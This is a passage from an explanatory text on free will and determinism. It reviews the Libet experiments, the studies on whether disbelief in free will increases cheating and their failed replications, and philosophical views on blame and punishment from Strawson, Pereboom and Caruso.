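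Given this result, we can't assume that findings about arbitrary movements also apply to choices people make for reasons. Deliberate decisions may still have earlier causes in the brain.

Researchers still use Libet's method. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, found that moderately altering people's bodily sensations made no difference to intentional action in this kind of experiment. Such experiments help explain how people time and experience simple movements, but they don't test whether someone's reasons affect what she decides.

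If a future experiment found that Mara's brain settles on running half a second before she notices, she would be slightly wrong about when she decided. But if her thoughts about the race and the puddles had led her brain to that result, she would still have decided for those reasons. It would be far more disturbing if a scanner could show that she was going to run whatever she thought about in the meantime, because then her deliberation would make no difference. None of these experiments has produced a result like that.

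## Whether believing in determinism changes how people act

If determinism gives Mara no more reason to run than to stay in bed, believing in it should not change most of what she does. Psychologists have tried to test a similar idea by giving people arguments against free will and observing how they then behave. Early results suggested that people behave worse after such arguments, and some scholars concluded that the public should not hear them.

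### The cheating experiments

Vohs and Schooler's *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (2008) reported the two experiments that started this research. In the first, 30 students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage claimed that most scientists now regard free will as an illusion, and the other discussed consciousness without mentioning free will. The students then did 20 sums in their heads at a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault would make each answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Students who had read the passage against free will let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with just under 10 for the others.

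Students could cheat in this task by doing nothing, so the passage may only have made them passive. In the second experiment, with 122 students, cheating took some effort. Students spent a minute thinking about each of 15 statements, which supported free will, supported determinism or covered neutral topics such as sugar cane. They then worked on 15 test problems worth a dollar each, marked their own answers, shredded them and paid themselves from an envelope of coins. Two more groups could not cheat because an experimenter marked their answers. The students who read the deterministic statements and paid themselves took more money than the other four groups.

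Because of the shredder, the experimenters knew only how much each session of two to five students had taken, and one or two people may have done most of the cheating. Vohs and Schooler originally put the probability of such large differences among the five groups arising by chance below 1%, but a corrected version of the article puts it at 6.8%, just above the usual 5% limit. For the comparison between the determinism group and the rest, the probability is still below that limit, at 1%.

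Neither experiment tested belief in determinism on its own. One of the statements, that free will contradicts the fact that scientific laws govern the universe, expresses incompatibilism. Hobart or Dennett could accept determinism and reject that statement. At most, the results show how people act when they lose confidence in free will.

### Attempts to repeat them

In 2015 Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated the first experiment and found no effect on cheating. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, considered whether Crick's prose had been too difficult and the questionnaire about free will too unreliable. They tested 621 people, some with the earlier materials and some with an easier text and a better questionnaire. Neither version changed people's belief in free will or how much they cheated. People who believed less in free will were not more likely to cheat either.

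Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, had little more success in five studies with between 162 and 982 participants each. They calculated that the difference in cheating in the first of the original experiments was 0.88 standard deviations, which is very large for a short reading exercise. The difference was 0.08 in the study by Buttrick and colleagues.

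An experiment can show how a change in belief affects behaviour only if the text it uses changes what people believe. Genschow, Cracco, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, therefore examined separately whether the texts changed belief and whether behaviour changed as a result. They combined 145 experiments, including 95 unpublished ones because journals tend to prefer positive results. The table gives the average effects of arguments against free will, in standard deviations. The last column corrects for the fact that small studies tend to report larger effects, and gives a range where two correction methods produced different results.

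| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in free will | 119 | −0.29 | −0.33 to −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Punishing others | 9 | −0.15 | 0 |

An effect of 0.29 is small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read material against free will would have the weaker belief only about 58% of the time. Antisocial behaviour was the only kind of behaviour with a statistically significant average effect, and that average came mostly from small studies, while larger ones tended to show no effect.

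This is good evidence that the original effect was exaggerated, but not that the true effect is zero. The correction is unreliable because there were only eight experiments on cheating. The texts changed beliefs only slightly, and the change faded even within a session. Genschow and colleagues also suggest that people may hold firm views about cheating that don't depend on what they think about free will. That would fit the claim that determinism doesn't change people's reasons for acting.

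Newer studies have mostly added to the doubts. *Determined to conform*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a failed 2025 attempt to show that disbelief in free will makes people conform. Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026), in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, question whether reading a text against free will changes beliefs for long. In two experiments, people who had read such a text reported weaker belief in free will that day and the next, and in one experiment also a week later. In a third, the researchers made sure that participants didn't connect the later questionnaire with the earlier reading, and the lasting effect disappeared, so participants in the first two may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

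Although some findings in the field have failed to replicate, FORRT's *Belief in free will affects causal attributions when judging others' behavior* records a successful replication in 2024. The original research was about how readily people attribute others' actions to character rather than circumstances, which is closer to blame than to cheating.

### Fatalism and bypassing

Some people may become passive because they misunderstand determinism. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas*, Andrade, Gamboa and Campo-Redondo (2026) gave Venezuelan students either a deterministic text adapted from Crick or a neutral one, and then described an emergency. In one study, the students could pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Of those who had read the deterministic text, 33 of 44 said they would pull it, compared with 41 of 44 in the neutral group. In another study, 38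 of 44 students in the determinism group said they would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child, compared with all 44 in the neutral group. In a third study, the two groups did not clearly differ in their willingness to push a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

Andrade and colleagues call this pattern "moral inertia" and suggest that the students felt less able to affect events. The evidence is weak, because the emergencies were imaginary, the second result depends on six people, and nobody checked whether the text had changed the students' beliefs. Even if the effect is real, determinism doesn't justify it. A student who thinks that the child will drown or survive whatever anyone does has accepted the lazy argument. The meta-analysis also found that texts against free will slightly increase belief in fate, so some readers seem to take a fatalistic message from them.

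Eddy Nahmias and colleagues found a related mistake, which they call bypassing. Many people wrongly take determinism to mean that their wants, beliefs and decisions have no effect on what they do. If they were right, the causes of Mara's run would lead from 1900 to her legs without passing through her deliberation.

To investigate, they described people whose decisions were completely caused in one of two ways. In one version the causes were thoughts and desires, which had earlier causes of their own, and a strong majority of respondents judged the people free and responsible. In the other version the causes were events among neurons, and fewer than 20% did. The versions were equally deterministic, so determinism alone can't explain the difference. Respondents may have assumed that if neurons produce a decision, the person doesn't, which is the mistake Yudkowsky finds in news reports about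 brain scans. Crick's passage could lead readers to the same mistake, because it combines determinism with a description of people as collections of nerve cells.

David Rose and Shaun Nichols think people often first judge that determinism rules out free will and then infer that decisions would have no effect, rather than the reverse. A statistical model with this order fitted the data better. If Rose and Nichols are right, correcting the mistaken belief that decisions would have no effect might not turn many people into compatibilists. It could still help someone who has stopped training because "it's all determined", since they can accept that training makes people fitter without giving up determinism or incompatibilism.

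### Blame in experiments

Blame is a harder test of the claim that determinism makes no difference. Suppose a friend promised to meet Mara but stayed in bed, leaving her in the rain. She is angry, and part of her thinks he deserves to feel bad. Many incompatibilists would deny that he deserves this if determinism is true.

People's judgements about moral responsibility in a deterministic universe are unstable. Nichols and Joshua Knobe described such a universe and asked whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no, the incompatibilist answer. But when they described a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary, 72% held him fully responsible. Nichols and Knobe think strong emotion distorts the second judgement. Later studies found the same contrast without a clear difference in emotion,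 so it remains uncertain which answer better reflects what people believe.

Two experiments suggest that arguments against free will can make people more forgiving. *Accepting free will doesn’t exist may make us less hateful and ashamed* (Rationale, 2026), an article by one of the researchers, describes them. In the first, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone. Those who read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read that people have free will. In the second, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and those who read the arguments against free will were more forgiving and felt less hatred. Both groups still agreed that the wrongdoer was responsible and at fault.

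In these experiments, blame became somewhat less hostile but did not disappear. However, the comparison group in the first experiment had read a text in favour of free will, which may have made its members harsher. Participants in both experiments may also have guessed what the researchers expected, as Genschow, Protzko and Braem suspect of earlier studies. The meta-analysis mentions professional judges whose belief in free will weakened after they read a text against it, but whose judgments stayed the same.

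A large survey gives weak support to the forgiveness experiments. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, asked 8,917 people how much punishment someone deserved for minor wrongs, such as keeping too much change or driving away after denting a parked car. Within countries, people whose belief in free will was one standard deviation stronger gave answers only 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale. The importance they placed on religion was associated with a larger difference, 0.18 points. Countries with stronger average belief in free will did not show significantly more support for the death penalty. A survey can't show which attitude comes first, and some evidence suggests that wanting to punish someone strengthens people's belief in free will.

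### Whether resentment needs a theory

P. F. Strawson, the father of Galen Strawson, argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that determinism gives people no good reason to change their attitudes towards one another. He focused on what he called reactive attitudes, including resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt.

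Mara would stop resenting her friend if she learned that his alarm had failed, because he would not have shown her any disregard. She wouldn't resent a small child for breaking a promise either, since small children can't yet take a full part in adult relationships. Determinism doesn't turn every slight into an accident, and it can't make everyone abnormal. So determinism doesn't make the usual reasons for giving up resentment apply to everyone.

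Strawson also doubted that people could give up the reactive attitudes altogether. Mara can sometimes see her friend as a doctor sees a patient, as someone to understand, manage or treat, but if she saw everyone that way all the time, she would have no real friendships. Strawson thought that if people could choose whether to keep these attitudes, it would be rational to decide by what human life would gain or lose, not by whether determinism is true. In his view, the practice as a whole neither needs nor permits an outside justification.

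Strawson's point about excuses is a good answer to anyone who thinks determinism makes all wrongdoing accidental. But Pereboom's challenge starts from within the practice of excusing people, with their readiness to excuse the manipulated Professor Plum. Strawson's account of excuses doesn't explain how Plum differs from an ordinary person whose actions are determined, so compatibilists still need a reply to Pereboom's four cases.

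The psychological claim is also less of an obstacle than it seems. People can't stop feeling resentment on command, but they can decide not to dwell on it or act on it. If the forgiveness experiments hold up, hatred can weaken while people still hold each other accountable, a practice Pereboom wants to keep.

### Giving up desert

Pereboom rejects only blame that rests on basic desert, the idea that wrongdoers deserve blame just for having knowingly done wrong. He does not recommend treating everyone as a patient. Mara could still tell her friend that he let her down, ask him why, and expect him to do better. She would do this to protect herself from more wet mornings, repair the friendship and help him become more reliable. Disappointment and sadness could replace resentment.

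Gratitude and regret would change less. If the friend had turned up in the rain with coffee, Mara could be delighted and thank him warmly without thinking he deserved praise in the basic sense. If she stays in bed herself and does badly in May, she can wish she had trained and resolve to move the alarm clock, but she would have to give up the thought that she deserves to suffer for it. As Caruso explains, Pereboom thinks life without basic desert would still have meaning and might in some ways be better.

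Punishment would change most. Pereboom compares dangerous criminals to carriers of a deadly disease. The carriers don't deserve confinement, but the state may quarantine them to protect others if it treats them as well as it safely can and tries to cure them. Caruso develops this into a public health approach, which puts more effort into preventing crime by reducing causes such as poverty and untreated mental illness. Neither would allow the state to make prisoners suffer on the grounds that they deserve it.

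Critics reply that desert also protects people, because it forbids punishing the innocent and limits how harshly the state may treat the guilty. Quarantine seems to permit locking up someone who has committed no crime but probably will, and releasing a murderer who is certain never to kill again. Caruso can answer the first worry by pointing out that predictions of violence are often wrong and that people have a strong claim to liberty. These points make preventive detention hard to justify but don't rule it out in principle. On the second, he has to accept that such a murderer could go free unless confinement would deter others, which many people will find unjust.

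The philosopher Saul Smilansky argues that if prisoners don't deserve hardship, the state owes them compensation for it, and prisons would have to be so pleasant that they deterred nobody. That seems exaggerated. A hospital owes quarantined patients decent conditions but not luxury, and loss of liberty is unpleasant enough to deter many people.

Caruso's argument for reform doesn't require settling the debate about free will. He holds that anyone who deliberately harms another person must meet a high standard of justification, much as a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Philosophers have given serious reasons to doubt that anyone deserves to suffer, so desert alone is too uncertain a basis for imprisonment. Compatibilists can reply that they are more confident that some murderers deserve punishment than they are of any premise in Pereboom's argument. But that confidence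 would have to be very high to justify years in prison, much higher than Mara needs to justify being short with her friend for a morning.
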